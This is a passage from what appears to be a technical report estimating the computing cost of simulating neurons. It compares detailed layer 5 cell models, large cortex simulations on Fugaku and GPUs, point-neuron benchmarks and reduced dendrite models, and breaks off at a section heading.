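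The fit also involved no synapses. Hay and colleagues injected current through simulated electrodes and left out NMDA spikes because there was too little data on the number and location of the receptors. Later users add the synapses themselves. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020), for instance, adds AMPA, NMDA and inhibitory synapses with standard equations and spreads them evenly over the dendrites. The model's agreement with recordings therefore doesn't cover the way most people now use it, with thousands of synapses driving it at irregular times.

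### Counting the operations

Published counts of the cell's compartments disagree. Hay and colleagues report about 200 compartments, each at most 20 micrometres long. But Mäki-Marttunen, Devor and colleagues (2019), in *Computational Modeling of Genetic Contributions to Excitability and Neural Coding*, give the total length of the cell's dendrites as 12.7 millimetres, which would require at least 635 compartments of that size. They also count 196 sections (unbranched stretches), so the figure of 200 probably refers to sections. Beniaguev and colleagues' cell has 1,278 inputs, one excitatory and one inhibitory for each of 639 dendritic segments, which agrees well with 635.

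The usual time step is 0.025 milliseconds, or 40 steps per millisecond, so a model with 639 segments needs 25,560 segment updates per simulated millisecond. This is a rough estimate calculated from these figures, not a published count.

Each update has three parts:

- For the channels, each gate takes roughly 35 FLOPs, as in the Hodgkin-Huxley count.
- For the synapses, each segment has an AMPA, an NMDA and an inhibitory conductance. Each is the difference of two decaying variables, and the NMDA conductance also needs an exponential for the magnesium block. This comes to about 40 FLOPs.
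- For the voltage, setting up the segment's equation and solving it takes about 20 FLOPs.

The largest uncertainty is the number of gates. Beniaguev and colleagues give 12 ion channels per dendritic compartment, which probably includes the leak and the calcium dynamics, since Hay and colleagues list ten active currents. A channel in this model has up to two kinds of gate, one for activation and one for inactivation. Twelve channels with two gates each would have 24 gates and need 840 FLOPs, or about 900 with the synapses and the voltage.

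This figure is too high for most of the cell. According to Mäki-Marttunen and colleagues, the basal dendrites contain only the leak and the mixed-ion current, which has one gate. The apical dendrite contains seven of the ten active currents, with ten gates between them. If half of the segments are basal, the average is 5.5 gates per segment, and the total falls to about 250 FLOPs.

Taking the rates from tables cuts the cost of a gate to about 8 FLOPs.

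| Assumption | FLOPs per segment per step | FLOPs per simulated ms |
|---|---|---|
| 24 gates in every segment | 900 | 2.3 × 10⁷ |
| Gates only where the model has them | 250 | 6.4 × 10⁶ |
| Gates only where the model has them, with rates from tables | 104 | 2.7 × 10⁶ |

Other assumptions change the middle figure by less than a factor of five. Counting 20 FLOPs per exponential in the gates instead of ten raises it to about 9 × 10⁶. A time step of 0.1 milliseconds lowers it to 1.6 × 10⁶ but makes the simulation somewhat less accurate. The total of several million FLOPs per millisecond is hundreds to thousands of times lower than a published estimate of about 10¹⁰ for the same model.

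The count covers two inputs per segment, which stand in for many more synapses. Beniaguev and colleagues describe their input as equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses at one spike a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses at four. Merging the synapses on a segment doesn't change the result if they all follow the same equations. This is true even of NMDA synapses, because in the standard model their nonlinearity depends only on the local voltage, which is the same for every synapse on the segment. The program can therefore add up their conductances and apply the magnesium block once.

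If each synapse needs its own state, for example because its receptors can saturate, the model has to update all 10,000 at every step. At about 12 FLOPs for an excitatory synapse and 6 for an inhibitory one, this adds 4.3 × 10⁶ FLOPs per millisecond, a substantial increase that still leaves the total near 10⁷. Separate synapse updates could dominate the computation for a point neuron, but they matter much less here because the channels already need so many FLOPs.

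### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025, Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. According to GeekWire (2025), each neuron had hundreds of compartments, and one simulated second took no more than 32 seconds to compute. The simulation used the full machine, which has more than 158,000 nodes and 7.6 million cores and can perform 4.42 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on the benchmark used to rank supercomputers. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a team member, told GeekWire that much smaller simulations at this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

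These figures are a poor guide to the compute a neuron needs. In 32 seconds, Fugaku could perform 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Dividing this by 9 million neurons and 1,000 milliseconds gives 1.6 × 10⁹ FLOPs per neuron per simulated millisecond. That is about 250 times the middle figure for the layer 5 cell model, even though the Fugaku neurons are much simpler. *Specifications and Limitations*, the documentation for the team's own simulator, Neulite, describes "perisomatic" cells, which have a detailed shape but carry their main ion channels only around the soma. Their dendrites are essentially passive cable. They have one type of synapse, with a conductance that rises and decays, and no NMDA receptor.

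A rough count for such a cell starts with 300 compartments, at about 20 FLOPs each to update the voltage. The average cell has 2,900 synapses, which add about 17,000 FLOPs at 6 each, and the channels at the soma add fewer than 1,000, for a total of about 24,000 FLOPs per step. With the 0.1-millisecond step in the sample configuration of Neulite's *File Formats*, the neuron takes about 2.4 × 10⁵ FLOPs per simulated millisecond. If the Fugaku run used the same step, it reached roughly 0.015 per cent of the machine's benchmark speed. Even if the count is off by a factor of ten, the figure is still far below 1 per cent.

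Spreading the network over so many cores probably explains much of this. Each node held about 57 neurons, little more than one per core. A core could do the arithmetic for one time step in about a microsecond, but the run took about three milliseconds per step, so nearly all the time must have gone on something else, such as exchanging spikes and waiting for other nodes. Run time therefore gives only an upper bound on the arithmetic a neuron needs, and here that bound is thousands of times too high.

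The run shows what the hardware can handle, and the researchers claim no more than that. The documented version of Neulite accepts only constant injected current as input, not recorded spike trains. The Allen Institute describes the simulated cortex as being in a resting state. Arkhipov said the model still lacks learning, the chemical signals that modulate whole regions, and detailed sensory input, among other things, and that building such a model doesn't make it complete or accurate.

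### Detailed cells on graphics chips

Graphics chips (GPUs) perform thousands of identical calculations at once, which suits the channel updates because every compartment uses the same equations. Detailed cell models can run on GPUs in CoreNEURON, an optimised version of the solver in the widely used NEURON simulator, and in Jaxley, which can also compute how its output changes with each parameter.

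Solving for the voltages suits GPUs less well, because the program can process a compartment only after every compartment further out on its branch. At the computational neuroscience meeting CNS 2026, in July, Neulite's developers presented a GPU version that processes separate branches in parallel. They tested it on a random network of 8,192 detailed neurons, four excitatory for each inhibitory one. The simulation ran 16 times faster on a desktop computer's NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3070 Ti GPU than on its Intel Core i5 processor. The GPU version ran best with 16 parallel threads per neuron.

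A speed-up of 16 compares two programs, and it depends on how well the slower one uses its processor. It doesn't measure how long a simulated second took. The speed-up also grew with network size, because a small network doesn't have enough work to use a GPU fully.

### The point-neuron benchmark

Many more comparable timings exist for networks of point neurons, because many groups have simulated the same network. That network, published in 2014, models the neurons under one square millimetre of cortex as four layers of excitatory and inhibitory leaky integrate-and-fire cells. It has on the order of 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects the results of more than a decade of attempts to run it faster.

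The real-time factor is the running time divided by the simulated time, so a factor below 1 means the simulation runs faster than real time. The energy per synaptic event is the energy the whole system draws from the wall while the simulation runs, divided by the number of times a spike arrives at a synapse. Ten simulated seconds contain about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion such arrivals. Neither measure includes the time or energy spent building the network.

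| Year | System | Real-time factor | Microjoules per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NEST simulator, 12 processor nodes | 2.47 | 9.9 |
| 2018 | NEST, 3 processor nodes | 4.58 | 5.8 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, a machine built for spiking networks | 20 | 4.4 |
| 2018 | GeNN simulator, one data-centre GPU | 1.84 | 0.47 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, improved software | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2022 | NEST, one processor node | 0.67 | 0.33 |
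| 2023 | GeNN, one RTX 4090 gaming GPU | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 reconfigurable chips | 0.05 | 0.048 |

When the model came out in 2014, simulating one second took several minutes. By 2023 the fastest system ran 20 times faster than real time. Between 2018 and 2023 the energy per synaptic event fell by about a factor of 100. In 2023 the gaming GPU used about 70 joules to simulate one second of the whole circuit.

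A fast result counts only if the simulation is accurate enough, and this benchmark sets a fairly loose standard. The simulated activity has to match reference data in its statistics, such as firing rates and correlations between cells, but individual spikes need not match. Senk and colleagues note that some of these statistics don't change even when every synaptic weight in a group is set to the group's average. Some programs therefore store one weight per group of cells and regenerate the connections from a random-number formula for each spike, which saves a lot of memory. These programs can't currently simulate learning, which requires a separate stored weight for each synapse.

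Comparing throughput shows how much computation the detailed cells need. Each system's throughput is roughly the number of neurons multiplied by the seconds simulated per second of running time.

| Simulation | Neurons | Cell model | Hardware | Seconds per simulated second | Neuron-seconds per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse-scale cortex, 2007 | 8 million | Point neuron, 1 ms step | 4,096 BlueGene/L processors | 10 | 8 × 10⁵ |
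| Brain-scale network, K computer | 1.86 billion | Point neuron | 82,944 nodes | 2,482 | 7.5 × 10⁵ |
| Cortical microcircuit, 2023 | About 100,000 | Point neuron, 0.1 ms step | One RTX 4090 | 0.27 | 3.7 × 10⁵ |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | Hundreds of compartments | All of Fugaku | Up to 32 | 2.8 × 10⁵ |

The figures for the 2007 run come from Modha (2007), who announced it, and those for the K computer, an earlier Japanese machine, come from *Digital Twin Brain* (2023). One gaming GPU simulates point neurons at about the same rate as all of Fugaku simulated detailed ones. The runs differ in firing rate, time step and synapses per cell, and the Fugaku run spread its neurons very thinly across the machine, so the gap between the cell models is smaller than this comparison suggests.

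### Why machines run far below their peak speed

If updating one neuron takes 10 FLOPs, the microcircuit needs about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per simulated second. Updating 100,000 neurons 10,000 times takes 10¹⁰, and the synaptic events add 10⁹ at one addition each. The RTX 4090 ran the simulation almost four times faster than real time, which works out to about 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or about 0.05 per cent of the card's peak of about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

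A chip reaches its peak speed only if every arithmetic unit has numbers to work on in every clock cycle, and memory can't supply them that fast. The RTX 4090's memory delivers about 10¹² bytes a second, or 2.5 × 10¹¹ numbers at four bytes each. To keep the arithmetic units busy, a program would have to perform more than 300 FLOPs for every number it fetches from memory.

Delivering spikes has a much lower ratio. Each spike in the microcircuit goes to nearly 4,000 synapses. For each one, the program looks up the target cell and the weight, reads the target's running total, adds the weight and writes the total back, so one addition takes four memory accesses. The targets are also scattered across memory, whereas chips are fastest at reading long runs of neighbouring numbers. This work grows with the firing rate. *Digital Twin Brain* describes a simulation of 1.6 billion neurons in which each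 simulated second took about 643 seconds to run for every 1 Hz of average firing rate.

Detailed cells should use a chip more efficiently, at least in principle. A segment of the layer 5 cell model takes about 250 FLOPs per step and stores perhaps 20 numbers, so it does much more arithmetic for each number in memory. The channel updates also run through the compartments in order. The perisomatic cells on Fugaku benefit much less because their dendrites contain almost no channels.

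Communication between machines adds delays that more processors can't remove. A spike has to reach every node that holds one of its target cells before the simulated delay along the axon runs out, and each node has to wait for the slowest one. In the microcircuit benchmark, using 12 processor nodes instead of 3 made the 2018 NEST simulation only 1.9 times faster and raised the energy per event by 70 per cent. neuroAIx runs 20 times faster than real time, so it has 5 microseconds to complete each 0.1-millisecond step. Senk and colleagues report that ordinary processor nodes need longer than neuroAIx's whole running time just to pass messages to each other.

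Programmers can reduce the time processors spend waiting for data. RIKEN, the institute that hosts Fugaku, describes a simulator called MONET that divides the brain into tiles and keeps computing while messages travel between distant tiles. It also works on blocks of data small enough to stay in the chip's fast on-board memory. With these methods, MONET simulated 86 billion neurons on Fugaku, and its running time stayed nearly constant as the network and the number of nodes grew together.

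Memory also limits how large a network a machine can run. Modha's mouse-scale network had 50 billion synapses and filled most of a machine's one terabyte of memory, or at most about 20 bytes per synapse. At that rate, the 100 trillion synapses that *CerebroSim* (2026) simulates on the LineShine supercomputer would take up 2 petabytes. Adding detail to the neurons would increase this total relatively little. A cell with 639 segments and 20 four-byte numbers in each takes up about 50 kilobytes, while 10,000 synapses at 20 bytes each take up 200 kilobytes.

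## Reduced models checked against detailed models

Modellers have reduced the computation needed to simulate a detailed neuron by building a two-compartment model by hand, shrinking the full dendritic tree with formulas, or replacing the tree with a few layers of sums and nonlinear functions. These reduced models need roughly ten to ten thousand times fewer FLOPs. They match the detailed model best when input is scattered over the tree and the cell fires often, and worst when NMDA receptors in single branches determine whether it fires.

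### Two compartments built by hand

The pyramidal cells of CA3, a region of the hippocampus, tend to fire in bursts. Traub, Wong and colleagues (1991) wrote that an earlier model of these cells produced realistic bursts but, unlike real cells, could not switch to a steady train of single spikes when the input got stronger. Their new model had 19 compartments. *Intrinsic and network rhythmogenesis in a reduced Traub model for CA3 neurons* (Pinsky and Rinzel, 1994) reduced it to two compartments with eight variables in total.

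The soma compartment contains the fast sodium and potassium currents that make ordinary spikes:

C dVs/dt = −gL(Vs − EL) − gNa m²h(Vs − ENa) − gK n(Vs − EK) + (gc/p)(Vd − Vs) + I/p

The dendrite compartment contains a calcium current and two slower potassium currents that depend on calcium:

C dVd/dt = −gL(Vd − EL) − gCa s²(Vd − ECa) − (gC cχ + gAHP q)(Vd − EK) + (gc/(1 − p))(Vs − Vd)

Vs and Vd are the voltages of the two compartments, and I is the current injected at the soma. The variables h, n, s, c and q are gates, m follows the voltage instantly, and χ rises with the calcium concentration, which is the eighth variable. The soma's share of the membrane is p, and gc is the conductance between the two compartments. The simulation library BrainPy sets p to 0.5 and gc to 2.1, compared with a leak conductance of 0.1 and a maximum sodium conductance of 30.

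A burst starts with a sodium spike in the soma, which sends current into the dendrite and raises its voltage. The soma recovers quickly, but the dendrite stays high, so current flows back and triggers further spikes. Open Source Brain's *Reduced CA3 cell model from Pinsky & Rinzel 1994* calls this exchange "ping-pong". Meanwhile, the calcium current produces a broad spike in the dendrite. Calcium builds up and opens the potassium channels, which end the burst, and the slower of the two potassium currents delays the next one. The exchange works only when the coupling is neither too weak nor too strong. With very strong coupling, the two voltages become equal and the cell acts as a point neuron.

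Like the 19-compartment model, the small model switches from bursts to steady spikes as the current into the soma rises. Steady input to the dendrite can make the small model burst 8 to 20 times a second, whereas steady input to the soma produces fewer than 8 bursts a second. This comparison tests firing patterns, a looser standard than matching individual spikes.

In a model with only one dendritic compartment, all synapses on the dendrite share one voltage. Two inputs on the same branch therefore strengthen each other no more than two inputs on opposite sides of the tree, and the model cannot produce an NMDA spike confined to one branch. It also has no separate basal and apical dendrites.

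Each compartment takes about as much computation as one Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, which Izhikevich puts at 120 FLOPs per step. The two compartments therefore take about 240 FLOPs per step, or 2,400 per simulated millisecond with steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Steps of that length are at least stable here. In BrainPy's settings, the soma has a capacitance of 3 and its conductances add up to about 49 with every channel open, so the voltage's time constant is never below 0.06 milliseconds, and forward Euler needs steps shorter than about twice that. Accurate spike times might need steps of 0.01 milliseconds, which would take 24,000 FLOPs per simulated millisecond, still less than 1/250 of the 6.4 million FLOPs of the detailed layer 5 cell.

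*Simulation of alcohol action upon a detailed Purkinje neuron model* collapsed the dendrites of a Purkinje cell, the large output neuron of the cerebellum, into one compartment, and the reduced model ran more than 400 times faster than the detailed one. The method preserves the resistance along the dendrite, then lengthens the compartment and narrows it to keep its volume constant. The modeller has to find the right length by trial and error. Without this step, the reduced model fails to reproduce the cell's characteristic three-phase firing.

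### Shrinking a whole tree by formula

*An efficient analytical reduction of detailed nonlinear neuron models* (Amsalem, Eyal and colleagues, 2020) describes Neuron_Reduce, a program that needs no hand-tuning. It replaces each dendrite that leaves the soma, and all its branches, with a single unbranched cylinder. The layer 5 cell model has eight basal dendrites and one apical dendrite, so it becomes a soma with nine cylinders.

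The method relies on two kinds of resistance. The input resistance at a point is the voltage change there per unit of steady current injected there. The transfer resistance between two points is the voltage change at one per unit of current injected at the other. In a dendrite without voltage-sensitive channels, the transfer resistance is the same in both directions.

The program works in three steps:

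1. It switches off the voltage-sensitive channels and calculates, for each original dendrite, the input resistance at the soma end and the transfer resistance from the electrically most distant tip to the soma.
2. It finds the cylinder with the same two values. The cylinder keeps the original membrane and fluid properties, so only its length and diameter are free, and two conditions fix both.
3. It moves each synapse and channel to the point on the cylinder that has the same transfer resistance to the soma as its original location. Synapses that land in the same compartment become one process in the simulator, but each keeps its own spike times.

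For steady current, the transfer resistance from the far end of a cylinder L length constants long is 1/cosh L times the input resistance. A length constant is the distance over which a steady voltage falls by 63 per cent in a very long cable. If the transfer resistance from the most distant tip is half the input resistance, then cosh L = 2 and L is about 1.32. The input resistance then gives the diameter. A synapse at distance X has a transfer resistance of cosh(L − X)/cosh L times the input resistance, so in this example a synapse whose transfer resistance is three-quarters of the input resistance is placed 0.36 length constants from the soma.

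Matching at steady current preserves the total charge that each synapse delivers to the soma, but not the peak voltage change it causes. Amsalem and colleagues tried matching at other input frequencies and found that steady current worked best.

They tested the program on the layer 5 cell model with its active channels restored, 8,000 excitatory synapses each firing 5 times a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each firing 10 times a second. The program cut the cell from 642 compartments to 50. The detailed cell fired 11.8 times a second and the reduced one 11.3 times. Their spike synchronization, roughly the share of spikes in each train that have a partner in the other, was 0.8. The matching window depends on the gaps between neighbouring spikes, so at 12 spikes a second, spikes tens of milliseconds apart can count as partners. A score of 0.8 is therefore weaker evidence than the same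 share of spikes matched within 2 milliseconds.

Simulating 50 seconds took 2,906 seconds with the detailed model and 68.7 with the reduced one, a speed-up of 42. With more synapses, the speed-up rises to about 250. Part of that gain arises because, above 75,000 synapses, the detailed model no longer fits in the processor's fast on-chip memory and slows down disproportionately.

Reducing the number of compartments and merging the synapses each had a modest effect, but doing both had a large one. This follows from the operation counts in the previous section. Separate synapses take about 108,000 FLOPs per time step, the channels and voltage take about 210 per compartment, and merged synapses take about 40 per compartment.

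| FLOPs per time step | 10,000 separate synapses | Merged synapses |
|---|---|---|
| 642 compartments | 243,000 | 160,000 |
| 50 compartments | 118,000 | 12,500 |

Either change alone saves at most half the work, because the other part of the work remains. Making both changes reduces the work about 19-fold. The measured speed-up is larger, probably because the simulator spends extra time on every separate synapse process. A modeller can also merge synapses in the detailed cell, and the reduced cell needs about one-thirteenth as much work as that version. The reduced cell needs 12,500 FLOPs per step, or about 5 × 10⁵ per simulated millisecond at 40 steps per millisecond.

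The reduced cell keeps some of the layer 5 cell's dendritic behaviour. When Amsalem and colleagues paired a spike at the soma with input to the upper dendrite, both the detailed and the reduced cell produced a calcium spike and a burst, although the reduced cell was more excitable and sometimes fired an extra spike. They also activated 12 synapses on one basal branch in different orders. The peak at the soma should be larger when the sequence runs from the tip towards the soma than when it runs outwards. The reduced cell preserved this ranking, but its peaks were too large by 1.7 millivolts with AMPA receptors alone and by 4.8 millivolts with both AMPA and NMDA receptors.

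The worst results came from NMDA receptors at low firing rates. Spike synchronization was poor until the cell fired more than about 7 times a second, whereas with AMPA receptors alone it was high at every rate. Many cortical cells fire closer to once a second, so the program is least reliable at the firing rates of a realistic network.

The cylinder causes this error. It preserves each synapse's transfer resistance to the soma but lowers the input resistance at the synapse itself, because it is thicker than the original branch. The same input then raises the local voltage less, which weakens the NMDA current. Branches merged into one compartment also share a voltage that tracks their average, so a spike in one branch is lost if its neighbours stay quiet. Amsalem and colleagues advise modellers who need such local events to simulate the full tree.

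The program also worked on 13 other cell models, including inhibitory cells and a human pyramidal cell. In a further test on 11 models of each of eight cortical cell types, average synchronization ranged from 0.43 to 0.86 across types. Turning the whole apical tree into one cylinder discards its branching, so *DendroTweaks, an interactive approach for unraveling dendritic dynamics* extends the method to intermediate levels of reduction.

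### Keeping chosen points on the tree

*Data-driven reduction of dendritic morphologies with preserved dendro-somatic responses* (Wybo, Jordan and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that lets the modeller choose which points on the dendritic tree to keep. Each point becomes one compartment, and the method finds the conductances that make the small model respond like the full cell at those points. It preserves how the chosen points affect each other and the soma.

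The starting point is a table of resistances, Z, whose entry for points i and j is the voltage change at i per unit of steady current injected at j. The small model has a matching table of conductances, G, that gives the current needed for any set of voltages. The two models agree if G is the inverse of Z.

For example, a soma and one dendritic point might have input resistances of 50 and 100 megohms and a transfer resistance of 25 megohms between them. Inverting the matrix of these resistances gives a small model with a coupling conductance of 5.7 nanosiemens and leak conductances of 17.1 nanosiemens at the soma and 5.7 in the dendrite. Injecting 100 picoamperes into the dendrite should raise its voltage by 10 millivolts and the soma's by 2.5. At these voltages in the small model, 57 picoamperes leak out through the dendrite and 43 flow to the soma, which adds up to the 100 injected.

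When the small model has many points, it can join only neighbouring compartments, so an exact inverse may not be available. The unknown conductances enter the equation linearly, and the method finds the closest fit by least squares. This fit has a single best solution, unlike the evolutionary search that Hay and colleagues ran for days to fit the layer 5 cell.

To add the voltage-sensitive channels, Wybo and colleagues unblock one type at a time and repeat the fit at −75, −55, −35 and −15 millivolts. They set each compartment's capacitance so that voltages decay at the right speed and adjust the leak to give the correct resting voltage.

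In the reported tests, 97 per cent of spikes in a reduced layer 5 cell fell within 6 milliseconds of spikes in the full cell, as did 89 per cent in a reduced Purkinje cell. But the dendrites in these tests had no voltage-sensitive channels apart from the NMDA receptors at the synapses, and the synapse clusters sat exactly at the points that the reduced cells kept. Both choices make the task easier than imitating the complete layer 5 cell under scattered input.

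With active dendrites, 11 compartments were enough to reproduce the layer 5 cell's response to coinciding input at the soma and upper dendrite, provided that the apical trunk had a compartment every 100 micrometres to let the spike travel up from the soma to the calcium zone. When Wybo and colleagues removed the trunk compartments, leaving five in total, the dendrite could still produce a calcium spike, but the paired inputs no longer caused a burst. An 11-compartment cell needs between 1 × 10⁵ and 2 × 10⁵ FLOPs per simulated millisecond, depending on how many channels each compartment contains.

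A reduced model needs more compartments when its input is scattered. Wybo and colleagues gave the basal dendrites of a layer 2/3 pyramidal cell 200 AMPA synapses, 200 inhibitory synapses and 20 clusters with NMDA receptors, and varied the input so that the cell fired between 0 and 8 times a second. Accuracy improved with more compartments, up to about three per 100 micrometres of dendrite, then levelled off. Including the dendrites' own channels raised the spike coincidence score by about 10 per cent.

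At that density, the layer 5 cell's 12.7 millimetres of dendrite would need about 380 compartments, compared with about 640 in the full model. The test covered only basal dendrites in a different cell, so the whole layer 5 cell may not need this many. Still, the result suggests that the 11-compartment cell is adequate for the computation it was designed to preserve, and that a reduced cell meant to handle any input might save less than half the computation.

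Wybo and colleagues also worked out when a modeller can delete a branch and move its synapses to the nearest remaining compartment. Moving a synapse towards the soma requires multiplying its strength by 1/(1 + Δz·g), where Δz is the difference in input resistance between the two places and g is the synapse's average conductance. If Δz is 500 megohms and g is 1 nanosiemens, the factor is 1/1.5, or 0.67. The rule works only if fluctuations in the conductance, multiplied by Δz, are much smaller than 1 + Δz·g. In this example, the fluctuations must stay well below 3 nanosiemens.

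Thick branches usually meet this condition because their input resistance changes slowly with distance, but thin branches often do not. An NMDA spike also breaks it because the spike needs a large, sudden rise in conductance. For a single isolated cluster of synapses, Wybo and colleagues could restore the spike by also adjusting the receptor's voltage threshold and other constants.

*The Neural Analysis Toolkit Unifies Semi-Analytical Techniques* (Wybo, 2026) adds calcium concentrations to the method and applies it to the layer 5 cell with all its channels. The full and reduced cells had similar calcium spikes and bursts, and their voltages agreed well under irregular input. The exact shape of a calcium spike differed between them in some cases, but it also differed between two ways of dividing the full tree into compartments, so some of the mismatch may come from numerical choices in the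 detailed simulation.

### The cell as a small layered network

Another approach leaves out voltages and channels altogether. Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* (2020) describes how Christof Koch, Gordon Shepherd and others simulated dendritic trees that could perform many logical operations, and how Yiota Poirazi came to see some neurons as multi-layer networks. In a two-layer version, each branch adds up its own inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped function. The soma then adds up the branch outputs and applies another function:

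output = g( Σ aᵢ · s( Σ wⱼxⱼ ) )

The inner sum runs over the synapses on branch i, and the outer sum runs over the branches. A one-layer version instead applies g to a single weighted sum of all the inputs.

Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003) compared both versions with a detailed model of a hippocampal pyramidal cell, using input patterns spread over the tree in widely different ways. According to results compiled by Carlsmith, the two-layer network explained 94 per cent of the variance in the cell's response and the one-layer network 82 per cent. The second layer therefore cut the unexplained variance from 18 to 6 per cent, and the typical error by a factor of about 1.7.

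The response here was the cell's firing rate under sustained input, so the score is little evidence of how well the model predicts the timing of single spikes. Herz and colleagues noted that a two-layer model of this kind failed when inputs varied in time.

Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) used varying inputs that imitated those a cell receives in a living animal. They predicted the voltage of a detailed layer 2/3 pyramidal cell with chains of time filters and nonlinear functions. Carlsmith quotes their finding that a linear sum followed by a single nonlinear function for the whole dendritic tree gave more than 90 per cent accuracy. This is the structure that did worse in the 2003 test.

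The inputs probably explain much of the difference. If active synapses are scattered evenly, the branches receive similar totals, and one function applied to the overall sum gives nearly the same result as a separate function for each branch. The 2003 patterns deliberately varied the spread, so the same number of active synapses could be placed on one branch or on many. How much the branches matter then depends on how often real inputs cluster, which recordings from living animals can't yet show well.

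A model that explains more than 90 per cent of the variance in voltage can still make errors in spiking. At 90 per cent, the typical error is about a third of the voltage's standard deviation, enough to move or remove a spike when the cell is near threshold.

Brette and Gerstner (2005) compared a point neuron, the adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire model, with a detailed model spike by spike. The point neuron has an exponential term that makes the voltage rise rapidly near threshold and a second variable that slows firing after each spike. It predicted 96 per cent of the detailed model's spikes to within 2 milliseconds. They injected fluctuating synaptic conductances at a single point, so the test shows that two variables can replace the ion channels that generate spikes, but not whether they can replace dendrites. One 0.1-millisecond step takes about 25 FLOPs, including 10 for the exponential,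 so simulating a millisecond takes about 250 FLOPs.

The costs in the table below are rough counts made the same way as before. The counts for the two layered models assume 10,000 synapses at one spike a second, 10 FLOPs per nonlinear function and an update every millisecond. The two-layer network has 40 branches.

| Reduced model | Detailed model it was compared with | Agreement | FLOPs per simulated ms |
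|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron_Reduce, 50 compartments | Layer 5 cell | Spike synchronization of 0.8 at 12 spikes a second | 5 × 10⁵ |
| Wybo and colleagues, 11 compartments | Layer 5 cell | Same burst when soma and dendrite inputs coincide | 1–2 × 10⁵ |
| Pinsky and Rinzel, 2 compartments | CA3 cell with 19 compartments | Same kinds of bursting and steady firing | 2,400–24,000 |
| Two-layer network | Hippocampal pyramidal cell | 94% of variance | 460 |
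| Adaptive exponential point neuron | Cell driven at one point | 96% of spikes within 2 ms | 250 |
| One nonlinear function for the whole tree | Layer 2/3 cell | Over 90% accuracy for voltage | 20, plus the time filters |

The rows use different cells, inputs and scores, so the table doesn't rank the models by accuracy.

### Why a tree might add little computation

Dario Amodei, then a technical advisor to the foundation that commissioned Carlsmith's report and now head of Anthropic, proposed a general reason dendrites should need few extra operations. Many dendritic effects amount to a nonlinear function applied to the sum of some of the cell's inputs. Because dendrites form a branching tree, signals from different synapses can merge but not split on their way to the soma. Each merger leaves at least one fewer separate signal, so 1,000 inputs allow at most 999 mergers. If each merger has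 one nonlinear function, the number of functions can't exceed the number of inputs.

Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. He counts 1 FLOP per addition and 10 per nonlinear function:

- The point neuron adds 1,000 inputs and applies one function, which takes 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs.
- The neuron with ten branches adds 100 inputs and applies one function in each branch, which takes 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 FLOPs. The soma adds the ten results and applies its own function, for another 20. The total is 1,120.

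Each branch adds 11 FLOPs, so ten branches raise the total by only 11 per cent. Even with one branch for every input, the total is 12,010 FLOPs, about 12 times the point neuron's total. Carlsmith gives the maximum increase as roughly 11-fold.

If any synapse could interact directly with any other, regardless of the tree, the computation could grow with the square of the number of synapses, and 10,000 synapses have about 50 million pairs. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* records that Marblestone, a neuroscientist then at Google DeepMind, found the tree argument consistent with his own view, because activity in one part of the tree can't quickly influence a distant part. He wanted a more precise version of the argument. He also saw a possible conflict between it and the finding that imitating a detailed cell took a seven-layer network, though he wanted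 to know how thoroughly the network's developers had searched for a smaller one.

Signals in real dendrites also travel outwards, but this alone doesn't undermine the limit. The detailed simulation handles flow in both directions at eight FLOPs per compartment, so the work still grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

The figure of 10 FLOPs per nonlinear function is a weaker part of the argument, because the dendritic tree limits the number of functions but not their complexity. The state of a compartment with channels and NMDA receptors depends on its recent past, and simulating it takes about 250 FLOPs per step in the detailed cell. If branches need that much detail, a limit on their number doesn't show that they take little compute. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann, one of the experts he consulted, was sceptical of the argument.

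The argument also assumes that the point neuron adds up all its inputs at every time step, which an event-driven simulation avoids. If 1,000 synapses each receive one spike a second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond. Updating the point neuron each millisecond then takes one addition and one function evaluation, or 11 FLOPs. Updating a neuron with 100 branches, including every branch, takes 1 + 100 × 11 + 10 = 1,111 FLOPs each millisecond, about 100 times as many. With 1,000 branches, it takes about 1,000 times as many.

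The increase is smaller for a cell with more synapses, because the point neuron has more spikes to add up. With 10,000 synapses each receiving one spike a second, 10 spikes arrive per millisecond and the point neuron takes 20 FLOPs.

| Branches updated every millisecond | FLOPs per ms, 10,000 synapses | Increase over the point neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 3.8-fold |
| 10 | 130 | 6.5-fold |
| 100 | 1,120 | 56-fold |
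| 1,000 | 11,020 | 551-fold |

The first row matters because Stephen Baccus, another neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, recalled estimates by Bartlett Mel that about five dendritic subunits would be enough. Even the figure in the last row is nearly 600 times lower than the figure for the detailed layer 5 cell.

A program could avoid some of these updates by recalculating a branch only when a spike reaches it, as long as a formula gives the branch's state after any gap. It could also collect inputs over several milliseconds and then compute the output for the whole interval, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith. Because NMDA spikes last so long, branches dominated by them might need updating only every few milliseconds. With 100 branches and 10,000 synapses, updating the branches every 5 milliseconds and the soma every millisecond would cut the average from 1,120 to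 about 240 FLOPs per millisecond.

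## Simple models checked against recordings from real neurons

A reduced model can closely match a detailed one and still mispredict a real cell. Since 2007, neuroscientists have run open competitions that test neuron models on recordings. When an electrode injects a fluctuating current into the body of a pyramidal cell, the best point-neuron models predict most of the cell's repeatable spikes with only a few variables. But this test bypasses the dendrites, and nobody can yet run an equivalent test with thousands of synapses.

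### The standard experiment

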